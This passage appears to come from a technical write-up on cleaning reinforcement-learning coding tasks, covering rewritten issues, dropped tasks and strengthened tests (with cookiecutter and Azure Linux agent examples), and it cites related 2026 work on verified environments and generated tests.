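| Drop the task | The reference patch is wrong, or the tests demand one particular implementation | Fewer and less varied tasks |

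The team rewrote 1,233 issues, including one from cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The original issue was that the tool deletes existing files when a user's script fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require it to keep the files when the template itself contains an error, so a patch that fixes only the original issue gets no reward. The rewritten issue is a request for the tool to keep existing files whenever it stops early, which a user could reasonably want.

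Rewriting the issue makes less sense when the test depends on an implementation detail. In a task from Microsoft's Azure Linux agent, the help text omits one option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text solves the problem but gets no reward, because the test requires the function to return the text instead of printing it. Adding that requirement to the issue would turn a bug report into an instruction to copy the reference patch. The team dropped such tasks instead of loosening their tests.

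Dropping tasks was by far the most common remedy in the first pass, which removed 10,361 of the 17,861 tasks. Strengthening the tests later recovered almost half of those removed. It couldn't safely recover another 307 tasks that had both weak tests and an inadequate reference patch, because there was no sound solution to check the new tests against.

Removing or repairing broken tasks can also help outside coding. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, AI-generated web environments could be completed. Small models learned more in checked environments, even with the same reward for finishing a task, because failures there were more likely to be the model's fault.

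When generated tests reject solutions previously labelled correct, it isn't always clear whether the tests or the solutions are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes tests that reject many such solutions. If removing a few tests resolves the conflict, the researchers remove them and keep the problem. If most of the tests would have to be removed, the researchers drop the problem, because they can't tell whether the tests are wrong or the solutions all share a bug that nobody had noticed.
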